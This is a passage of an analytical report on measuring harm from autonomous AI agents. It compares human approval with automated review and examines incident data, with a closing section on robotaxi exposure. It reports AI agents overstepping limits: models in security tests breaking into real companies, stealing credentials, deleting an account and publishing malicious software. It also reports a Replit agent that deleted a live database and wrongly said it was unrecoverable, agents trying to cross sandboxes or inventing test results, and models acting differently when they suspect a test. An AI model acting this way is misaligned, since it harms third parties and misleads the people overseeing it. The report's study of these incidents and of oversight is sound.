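The 53.9 percent in the middle column is the rate at which people caught overreach, not a measure of automated review. Before the study began, Yan had a model judge each action. It allowed 8 of the 11 necessary actions and referred the other 3 to the user, along with all 7 cases of overreach. People then approved 46 percent of the overreach referred to them. If the model had blocked the actions it referred, it would have stopped all of the overreach, along with the 3 necessary actions.

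The first two columns show that people's catch rate was about 6 points lower when they saw 10 prompts than when they saw 18, although one might expect them to read fewer prompts more carefully. The difference could be due to chance, since Yan's estimates of the other differences are uncertain by about 12 points in each direction. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may also be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic found after 50.

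Participants who set rules in advance could choose to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, but the difference was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random.

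An action can also overreach without doing harm. In the group that reviewed every action, 88 percent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Many of them may have welcomed it. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate from 60 to 68 percent. People might prove to be better reviewers than these figures suggest if a study counted only the actions they later regretted.

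People's own impressions are a poor guide to how well they are supervising, so a company can't find out whether its approvers are effective by asking them. Yan's participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, even though one blocked much less overreach. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents were about equally confident on every task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially.

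### Why people's catch rates differ

Anthropic's testers stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants stopped about 60 percent of overreach. One likely reason is that Yan's participants had no job except to judge the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding work when the dangerous prompt appeared. A real developer's situation is closer to the testers'.

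How the prompt describes an action also matters. Yan described every action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a shell command may mean little even to a programmer in a hurry. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of better prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by asking 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but the file contains data that the user told the agent not to share.

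| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

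Each version had only 20 participants, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. But the overall improvement is large, and it is similar to Caper's improvement from giving an automated reviewer more information. People also refused slightly more harmless requests and took about twice as long, and someone who faces a hundred prompts a day may not spend half a minute on each.

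People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe and 39 percent of the actions in Yan's were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Dangerous commands are probably rarer still in real work, so the higher human catch rates are likely too optimistic. However, rarity reduced the catch rate in the image searches only from 93 to 70 percent, so rarity alone probably does not explain a catch rate of 14 percent.

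Higher stakes might make people more careful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. None of the human reviewers in these three experiments risked their own files or money, which may have lowered all the human catch rates but does not easily explain why Anthropic's is so much lower than the others.

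| Reviewer | Test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People | Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 14% |
| People | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% |
| People | Yan, approval of every action | 60% |
| People | Hossain and colleagues, organized information | 76% |
| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 19% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
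| Auto mode | Anthropic, same commands as the testers | 89% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overeager actions | 90% |

Only Anthropic's tester study gave human and automated reviewers the same commands, so it is the only fair comparison in this table. Pairing a high number from the table for one kind of reviewer with a low number for the other could support either side. The study supports replacing ordinary users' approval with auto mode when commands are clearly dangerous. It is still unknown which reviewer is better for ambiguous requests, or whether auto mode is better than experts who read every prompt about a critical system.

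### A trial that would settle more

The most useful next experiment would randomly assign developers to manual approval or automated review in their real work and count the resulting harm. Random assignment would prevent people from choosing manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Researchers should assign people rather than single sessions, because habits take time to form and could carry over between sessions. The trial would have to last months to include approval fatigue. Both groups would need the same model, permissions and rules about which commands can run without review, so that only the reviewer differed.

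Another group could use automated review for most actions and human approval for the few that affect critical systems. This is close to what Anthropic recommends, and it might keep people attentive by asking them less often. Yan's result casts some doubt on this, since people still approved almost half of the overreach when a model chose what to show them.

The researchers would need to look for harm in a random sample of all sessions, not only those that a safety system had flagged. People who did not know whether a human or an automated system had reviewed a session would grade any harm on a severity scale fixed in advance. The results should include both harm per task and total harm, because automated review may lead people to do more tasks. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes, though these users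 chose the mode themselves.

Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If R is the rate ratio, the number of harmful sessions needed in the manual group, for 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, is approximately:

7.8 × (1 + R) / (1 − R)²

If auto mode's true rate ratio were 0.38, as in Anthropic's flagged sessions, an experiment would need about 28 harmful sessions in the manual group to detect the difference. If one manual session in 10,000 were harmful, which is an invented figure, each group would need about 280,000 sessions. If the true ratio were 0.8, each group would need about 3.5 million. Both group sizes would be larger in practice, because sessions by the same developer are not independent.

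Researchers could learn about catch rates sooner by planting harmful proposals during the trial and blocking them before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this way of testing whether reviewers have stopped paying attention, and Mitchell and colleagues make a similar suggestion. The planted proposals should be rare, since people who see many of them will start to expect danger. They would also help explain the main result. If automated review caught more planted proposals than human reviewers did but did not reduce harm, the agent might be causing harm in other ways, or the planted proposals might not resemble real harmful ones.

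Anthropic may already have the data for a partial answer. When it made auto mode the default on some plans in August, Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Researchers could check whether harm fell more among users whose default changed than among those whose default did not. This comparison would be less reliable than random assignment because the plans have different kinds of users, but it would reduce the bias from users choosing their own mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, so the comparison would need records from before that change.

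## Incidents in agent tests and in everyday use

Without a trial of that kind, much of the evidence about harm from agents comes from incident reports. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests, and researchers collected hundreds of public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. Such reports help people learn what can go wrong, but they are much less useful for estimating marginal risk, because few include how much work the agents did and none includes how often people cause the same damage.

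### What a test incident can show

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. A sandbox for testing an AI agent might have a few simulated computers, invented company data and no internet connection. If the agent deletes the data, the testers restore a copy and start again.

Developers use sandboxes to test behaviour that would be too dangerous on real systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common security test, the agent has to break into a simulated computer and find hidden information. Developers usually run these exercises without the safeguards a released model has, to learn what the model itself can do.

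An incident in such a test is good evidence that a model will take a harmful action in at least some conditions, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work, where few users ask an agent to attack anything and the safeguards are on. It also doesn't show how much risk autonomy added, unless people attempted the same exercise.

The harm becomes real if the sandbox fails to isolate the agent, but these limits still apply. A break-in during a test counts toward the total harm from developing AI agents, but the rate of accidents per everyday task should not include it.

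### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta confirmed one case in August and Google confirmed three in September.

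The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, and had a similar cause. Anthropic told its model Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini also had unintended internet access, and that the fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real one. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called this the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026)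 explains that OpenAI's agent instead reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

| Developer | Incidents | Test runs involved | Records searched | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Copied data and credentials, a deleted account, malicious software on 15 systems |
| Meta | 1 | Not published | Not published | Changes to a company's internal systems |
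| Google | 3 | Not published | Not published | Unauthorized access, but no information retrieved |

Anthropic published by far the most detail. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model entered one company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real.

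In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and had tried to abandon it, but another configuration error kept the test running.

The harm in the other companies' cases is harder to assess. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information, and Sabin adds that it stopped once it recognized the companies were real. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but the public radio station WUWM (2026) reports that the company declined to give more details at the time.

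### What the developers concluded

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not intend. It changed its view after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two faults in the models themselves. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

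The replays suggest that the two production models needed different corrections. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, and stronger evidence that it was real hardly changed its actions until that evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. In replays from the original record, it took some action against the company 69 percent of the time. This fell to 23 percent when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the instructions explicitly prohibited access. The original instructions had not listed which systems were off limits, so clearer instructions might have prevented this incident.

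Chance also affected how much harm followed. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, the model stopped again in only about 5 or 6 percent of attempts. One run in which a model stops is therefore poor evidence that it will stop the next time.

Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude is not told to carry out an attack and has more safeguards. That is plausible, but one of those safeguards, auto mode, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 percent of the internal model's. Anthropic expects it would have prevented harm in the first two cases.

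It is less clear how a person would have behaved. Anthropic argues that a human participant would probably have realized this was no longer just an exercise, given the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package. These included searching for ways to pay for a phone number, which a contest would be unlikely to require.

But this is Anthropic's judgement, not a measurement, because Anthropic did not test human players in the same misconfigured environment. A person who knew only the target's name might also have attacked the wrong company, although they would have had many chances to notice during hours of work. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring them in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

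### Whether the tests give a rate

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. But four of the six attacked the same company for the same reason, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting them as one leaves three independent incidents, which would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 16,000.

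The choice of denominator matters even more than chance.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the widest search, about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests in the first search, 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Tests with an open connection, if there were 1,000 (invented) | 6 | 1 in 167 |

The widest search included training exercises and many tests unrelated to security, most of which probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. The best measure of exposure would be the number of security tests that actually had an open connection, but Anthropic has not published it. The incident count also depends on the search, since the first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

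Google and Meta have not published how many tests they ran, so their incidents can't be used to calculate a rate. METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but finding no incidents puts an upper bound on the rate only if the number of runs is known.

These cases also don't give a reliable count of break-ins across the industry. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so the incidents might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked. A company that searches its records thoroughly will appear to have more incidents than one that waits for complaints.

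### Reports of damaged files

Everyday incidents usually become public because a user complains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, about 70 percent of them from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The paper classifies only 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 are weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

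They then looked for causes in the model, the user's review, and the harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools). Many reports had several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed protections (147), permission rules too loose or too strict (130) |
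| User's review | 105 | Everything approved in advance (80), prompts that did not show the effect (31) |

Problems with the harness contributed to three quarters of the reported incidents. For example, a harness might stop an agent from deleting a file with its built-in tool but let it delete the same file with a typed command. Keeping a person in charge would not necessarily prevent such accidents, but better software could make both supervised and unsupervised agents safer.

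In 80 of the reports, or 28 percent, users had approved everything in advance. Whether that is a lot depends on what share of all agent use took place without approvals. The following table shows that the rate ratio varies widely with this share of use, assuming people were equally likely to report problems with or without approvals.

| Share of use with approvals off (invented) | Rate of reports with approvals off, relative to other use |
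|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 |

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all prompts off, which would give the middle row. However, that figure is for one product in June 2026, while the reports cover 13 products over the previous two years. Sessions without prompts may also include more actions, and not all of the other 210 reports involved a careful human reviewer. The study is good evidence that switching approvals off contributed to accidents, but it cannot show whether this raised the accident rate.

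The same problem prevents a comparison of products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex in 61, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report problems.

The study is more informative about severity. Among reports in which the outcome was known, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial work to repair and 31 percent were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower. Unnoticed harm is also missing from the reports, apart from some cases that security researchers discovered.

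The severity of an incident depends on what the agent does and whether someone can undo the damage. Researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Similarly, a company with good backups could lose much less work to mistaken deletions, even if agents made just as many.

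### Would a person have deleted the database?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to make no more changes. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

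If Lemkin had used the same agent but had to approve every command, he would probably have refused an approval prompt that plainly described deleting the live database, since he had just asked for no changes. But he might have approved a technical command whose effect was unclear, as many people did in the approval experiments. Autonomy removed a chance to prevent the loss, although nobody can say how good that chance was.

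A developer working without AI would have had less reason to touch the database after an instruction to stop. But failing to separate test and live data would have been dangerous for that developer too. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, mistook the main database server for another one and deleted data from it. GitLab lost about six hours of database changes, and several of its backup methods had failed. In both cases a single mistake could destroy live data, although the Replit agent disregarded an instruction and the GitLab engineer confused two servers.

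Some agents' mistakes are even closer to human ones. The study of 290 reports describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which that character represents on a command line. People can make the same mistake. Another agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. It is harder to imagine a competent developer doing that.

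Judging agents' accidents one at a time is biased, however careful the investigation, because it omits the accidents that agents would have avoided. Suppose agents and developers each work on 1,000 similar projects, and each group destroys five databases, all in different projects. An investigator might correctly conclude that a developer would have avoided all five of the agents' accidents. The real difference in losses is zero, because the agents would have avoided the developers' five accidents, but counting only the agents' accidents would put it at five per 1,000 projects.

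A collection of agent accidents leaves out the human accidents that agents would prevent, which is the reverse of the gap in the Chandler simulations.

### Evidence on human mistakes

People cause serious computer failures. In February 2017, an Amazon employee entered a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended, which disrupted a large part of the company's cloud storage service for about four hours. In a 2022 survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, nearly 40 percent of organizations reported a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years.

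These figures show that it would be badly wrong to assume human operators cause no accidents, but they do not provide the right baseline. The survey counts organizations over three years rather than mistakes per task, and it includes failures in running data centres that have little to do with writing code. It also covers only major outages, whereas many of the reports about agents concern one person's files. Surveys rarely record human mistakes of that size, such as a developer overwriting an afternoon's work.

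An agent and a person can also share responsibility for an incident. Bonifield (2026) reports that Meta employees had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours after an internal agent gave an employee inaccurate technical advice. A human colleague could have given the same bad advice. Both the agent and the employee contributed to the incident, so counting it as only an autonomous accident or only a human error would leave out part of the cause.

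### What incident databases count

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, but an entry does not always correspond to one event. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news about AI incidents. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry for break-ins at three organizations. Meta's break-in at one company appears to have two entries. Counting these entries would give Meta twice as many incidents as Anthropic.

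The two Meta entries also differ in the severity they report. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to the other company's systems and classifies them as harm to property, while its *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes no damage. Both summaries depend on news reports, so a person would need to compare and merge the entries before using them in a calculation.

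Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for employees to report safety problems. If OpenAI discloses more incidents next year, the cause could be more dangerous agents or better reporting by employees.

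Companies sometimes call incidents "isolated" when a rate would be more informative. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described Meta employees' posts about actions the company's Muse agent had taken without being asked. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, reports that these included reading private messages and posting bank balances, and that Meta called them isolated incidents. A handful of incidents in a hundred million tasks would support that description much better than a handful in a thousand, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many tasks the agent performed.

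### Why a rate per test run is not a rate per task

Tests avoid this problem because the testers know how many times they ran the agent, so they can compare rates between models, which they could not do with a collection of complaints. For example, Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in almost none.

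But a model that breaks the rules in 70 percent of test runs will not necessarily break them in 70 percent of its users' tasks. Testers choose situations in which doing so is possible and tempting, and most everyday tasks may offer no such opportunity. To estimate a real rate, researchers would need to know how often each kind of situation occurs:

Rate per real task = sum over situations of (share of real tasks × rate in that situation)

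In this invented example, a test measures how often two agents cheat. People ask one agent to make simple edits and the other to solve difficult problems, and both cheat only in situations like those in the test.

| Invented example | Agent for simple edits | Agent for difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with cheating | 60% | 4% |
| Real tasks that resemble the test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
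| Real tasks with cheating | 0.06% | 0.2% |

The agent that did much worse in the test cheats less often in real work, because it rarely encounters the conditions that lead it to cheat. If two agents did the same work, the test would be a better guide to which one is safer.

Anthropic's attempt to reproduce its incidents shows how much the rate of harmful behaviour depends on the test situation. In 150 simulated runs of an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The original security tests had led to a break-in once in about 23,500 runs. These rates are not directly comparable, because the two sets of tests involved different models and counted different outcomes, but much of the gap probably comes from the design of the simulation, in which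 an automated tester tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

Models may also behave differently when they think a test is not real. In every simulated run with severe harm, the model had expressed a correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The simulation could therefore overstate how often the model would cause harm when it knew the people and systems were real. It could also understate the danger if a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

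Different safety tests can rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* ran twelve models on four safety tests. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), a level chance could easily produce. Some disagreement is reasonable because the tests covered different kinds of risk, but a good score on one of them is still weak evidence of safety in general.

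Cheating rates also don't measure harm. If an agent invents a test result, it may cause an expensive failure, or a colleague may notice within a minute. Anthropic's tests didn't include people for comparison, and people also take shortcuts when a task is difficult and nobody seems to be checking. These figures help a company choose between agents, but not decide whether an agent is safer than its employees.

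### A record that would allow a comparison

A company could learn more from its own work if it recorded human and agent incidents in the same way. One practical measure is how often someone has to restore data from a backup. A restoration leaves a record whether a person or an agent caused the damage, so the measure depends less on people's willingness to admit mistakes. It would miss leaked information and other harm that a backup cannot repair, which the company would have to count separately.

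The company would also have to record exposure, severity and the autonomy setting in use. The figures below are invented.

| Invented monthly record | Developers without AI | Agent with approval | Agent without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Restorations from backup | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Restorations per 1,000 tasks | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Hours of work lost | 40 | 36 | 90 |
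| Hours lost per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The agent without approval has the lowest incident rate, but its accidents are more severe, so it loses more work per task than the agent with approval and slightly less than developers without AI. These comparisons require the number of tasks and the hours lost. A list of accidents alone would make the agent without approval look worst, with 12 restorations.

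Incident records need to give the autonomy setting at the time of each action. A single label for the session could be wrong, because the user may begin by approving commands manually and later allow a whole class of them. Each record should also show whether a person chose the action, approved it, could have interrupted it or saw it only afterwards. It should include the agent's version and permissions, since a change in either could explain a change in the incident rate.

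Investigators should search as hard for people's mistakes as for agents' mistakes. Anthropic used software to scan hundreds of millions of transcripts for a few break-ins, but few employers could search their employees' work that thoroughly, and many employees would reasonably object. A company could instead inspect a random sample of finished tasks without telling the inspectors who or what did each one. If people keep the most delicate work for themselves, agents could look safer only because their tasks are easier, so the company should also compare tasks of similar difficulty on similar systems.

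## From risk per action to total risk

Even a perfect record of incidents per task would not show whether autonomy reduces total harm, because people may give agents more work once they no longer have to approve each step. Marginal risk is autonomous exposure times harm per unit, minus human-operated exposure times harm per unit. If autonomy reduces the harm per unit, total harm therefore falls only while exposure grows by less than this factor:

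Break-even growth in exposure = human-operated harm per unit ÷ autonomous harm per unit

### How much extra work would cancel the benefit

In Anthropic's tester study, people let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116. The break-even growth is therefore 910 ÷ 116, or about 7.8. If switching to auto mode led agents to propose about 7.8 times as many equally severe dangerous commands, as much harm would get through as before.

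The threshold is this high because the testers stopped so few commands. The next table keeps auto mode's catch rate at 89 percent and varies the human catch rate. Only the first row uses a measured human rate.

| Dangerous commands that people stop | Break-even growth in dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.8 times |
| 40% | 5.4 times |
| 60% | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times |

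Anthropic's data from real sessions suggest a lower threshold than the tester study does. Among flagged sessions, auto mode's rate of serious harm per session was 0.38 times the manual rate. If that ratio held for all sessions, the benefit would be canceled if people ran 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode as they would have run manually.

There are two published figures for how much more agents do in auto mode. One is the 25 percent increase in code changes among Team and Enterprise adopters. For the other, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Auto mode would still let through 84 percent less harm than the testers did if dangerous commands had grown by 25 percent, but 15 percent more if they had grown ninefold.

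Neither figure measures the growth in dangerous commands. Counting code changes doesn't show how many commands an agent ran, because it may run ten or a thousand to produce one change, and some of its work, such as searching logs, produces none. The ninefold figure can overstate that growth, because removing approval prompts lengthens the time between interruptions even if the agent does the same work. For example, an agent could stop once during a task instead of nine times and still run the same commands.

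Some users run much more in auto mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, the driverless-car company, who usually has three or four sessions open at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which few people would do if they had to stay up to approve each command. But the article promotes the product, so its examples probably come from unusually enthusiastic users. The engineer also returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code, and another user does so for work on live systems. If people keep their riskiest work under manual approval, the number of dangerous commands in auto mode will grow more slowly than the number of commands overall.

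Anthropic could estimate the growth directly by running its classifier silently in manual sessions and comparing how many commands per user it flags in each mode. It would also need to know what the extra work replaces. If a developer would otherwise have written an agent's additional code changes by hand, the total no longer includes the mistakes the developer would have made.

### Empty miles and extra trips

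Robotaxis add to total driving because they travel empty between passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed the monthly figures that Waymo gives to the California Public Utilities Commission. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in the state to complete 13.8 million trips. They carried a passenger for 53.6 percent of that distance, which means they drove 0.87 empty miles for every mile with a passenger. Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York drive 0.49, according to Streetsblog SF (2026). Waymo's share of miles with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent in mid-2025.

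The table below converts the crash rates per mile from Waymo's comparison into rates per passenger mile. A passenger mile here is a mile driven with someone aboard who wants to make the trip. This includes the driver of a private car but not a ride-hailing driver.

| | Miles driven per passenger mile | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million passenger miles |
|---|---|---|---|
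| Waymo | 1.87 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Private car | 1.00 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Human-driven ride-hailing | 1.49 | 3.77 | 5.62 |

Waymo's advantage over private cars falls from 82 percent per mile to 67 percent per passenger mile. Its advantage over ride-hailing is 78 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply California's empty miles to Waymo's crash rate in five metropolitan areas and assume that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as average drivers. They also assume that empty robotaxis crash as often per mile as occupied ones, which seems about right. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 48 percent of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, close to the share of miles that they drive empty.

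Total harm also depends on how people would have travelled otherwise. A robotaxi trip that replaces a private car trip removes some human driving from the road. One that replaces a walk, or that nobody would otherwise have made, removes none, so any crash it has is an extra one. If r is the share of passenger miles that replace private car miles, then:

Change in injury crashes per million passenger miles = 1.25 − 3.77 × r

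Total injury crashes fall if more than one third of passenger miles replace private car miles. The reduction is 2.5 crashes per million miles if all of them do, and 0.6 if only half do.

There is little direct evidence on what robotaxi trips replace. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that Waymo had offered no proof that it was getting people out of their own cars, and noted that total driving in San Francisco had risen. Driving can rise for many reasons, so the increase is weak evidence about Waymo's effect, but the share of Waymo trips that replace private driving does need to be measured. The nearest evidence concerns human-driven ride-hailing. The news site 48 Hills describes a study in which University of California, Davis, researchers tracked the travel of 9,600 Californians. More than half of the Uber and Lyft trips replaced walking, cycling, carpooling or public transport, or created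 new vehicle miles. If robotaxi passengers make similar choices, the share of trips that replace driving could be a little above one third.

Waymo's low crash rate limits how many injury crashes extra robotaxi traffic would add. Streetsblog SF reports an estimate that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if they replaced no taxi trips. At Waymo's current rate, those cars would be in about 72 injury crashes a year. Replacing about 52,000 miles a day of average human driving would prevent as many crashes as the robotaxis added. Futurism reports a study that found automated vehicles increase total driving in American cities by 6 percent. If robotaxis did all of that extra driving and replaced no human driving, injury crashes would rise by about 1 percent.

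These calculations leave out the effect of extra traffic on everyone else. Congestion could cause more collisions between other drivers, or it could make serious ones rarer by slowing traffic. The calculations also leave out injuries that people would have suffered while walking or cycling.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose another robotaxi company has 40 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars drive empty as much as Waymo's do. Its crash rate per passenger mile would be 1.12 times that of private cars (0.6 × 1.87). The company could advertise a 40 percent improvement even though crashes would increase as people switched from their own cars to its robotaxis.

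Trips are an even less reliable unit because their length varies. Waymo's cars drove about 6.3 miles per trip in California, including miles without passengers, which implies roughly 4 injury crashes per million trips. Comparing this rate with that of private cars would favour whichever group made shorter trips.

Software offers more units to choose from. In this invented example, developers and an agent complete the same 1,000 tasks.

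| Invented example | Developers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 4,000 | 500 |
| Commands | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents | 4 | 6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 1 | 12 |
| Incidents per 100,000 commands | 8 | 3 |

The agent looks safer per command, but only because it runs four times as many commands to do the same work. It looks far worse per hour, mainly because it works eight times faster. Risk per task is the best measure for deciding who should do the work, since both groups complete the same tasks. The staff who repair the damage can still use the hourly rate to estimate how quickly incidents could arrive while an agent is running.

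### When many copies fail together

Adding up average harm also hides how incidents are spread over time. Thousands of cars may run the same software and depend on the same remote staff, so one problem can stop many of them at once.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and made the traffic jams worse.

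In a filing with the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to move it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

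Asking remote staff for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can fail for a fleet. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars usually get a quick answer. If 24 arrive, the queue grows by 4 a minute, and after an hour a car has to wait 12 minutes. A test with a few cars would not reveal this problem.

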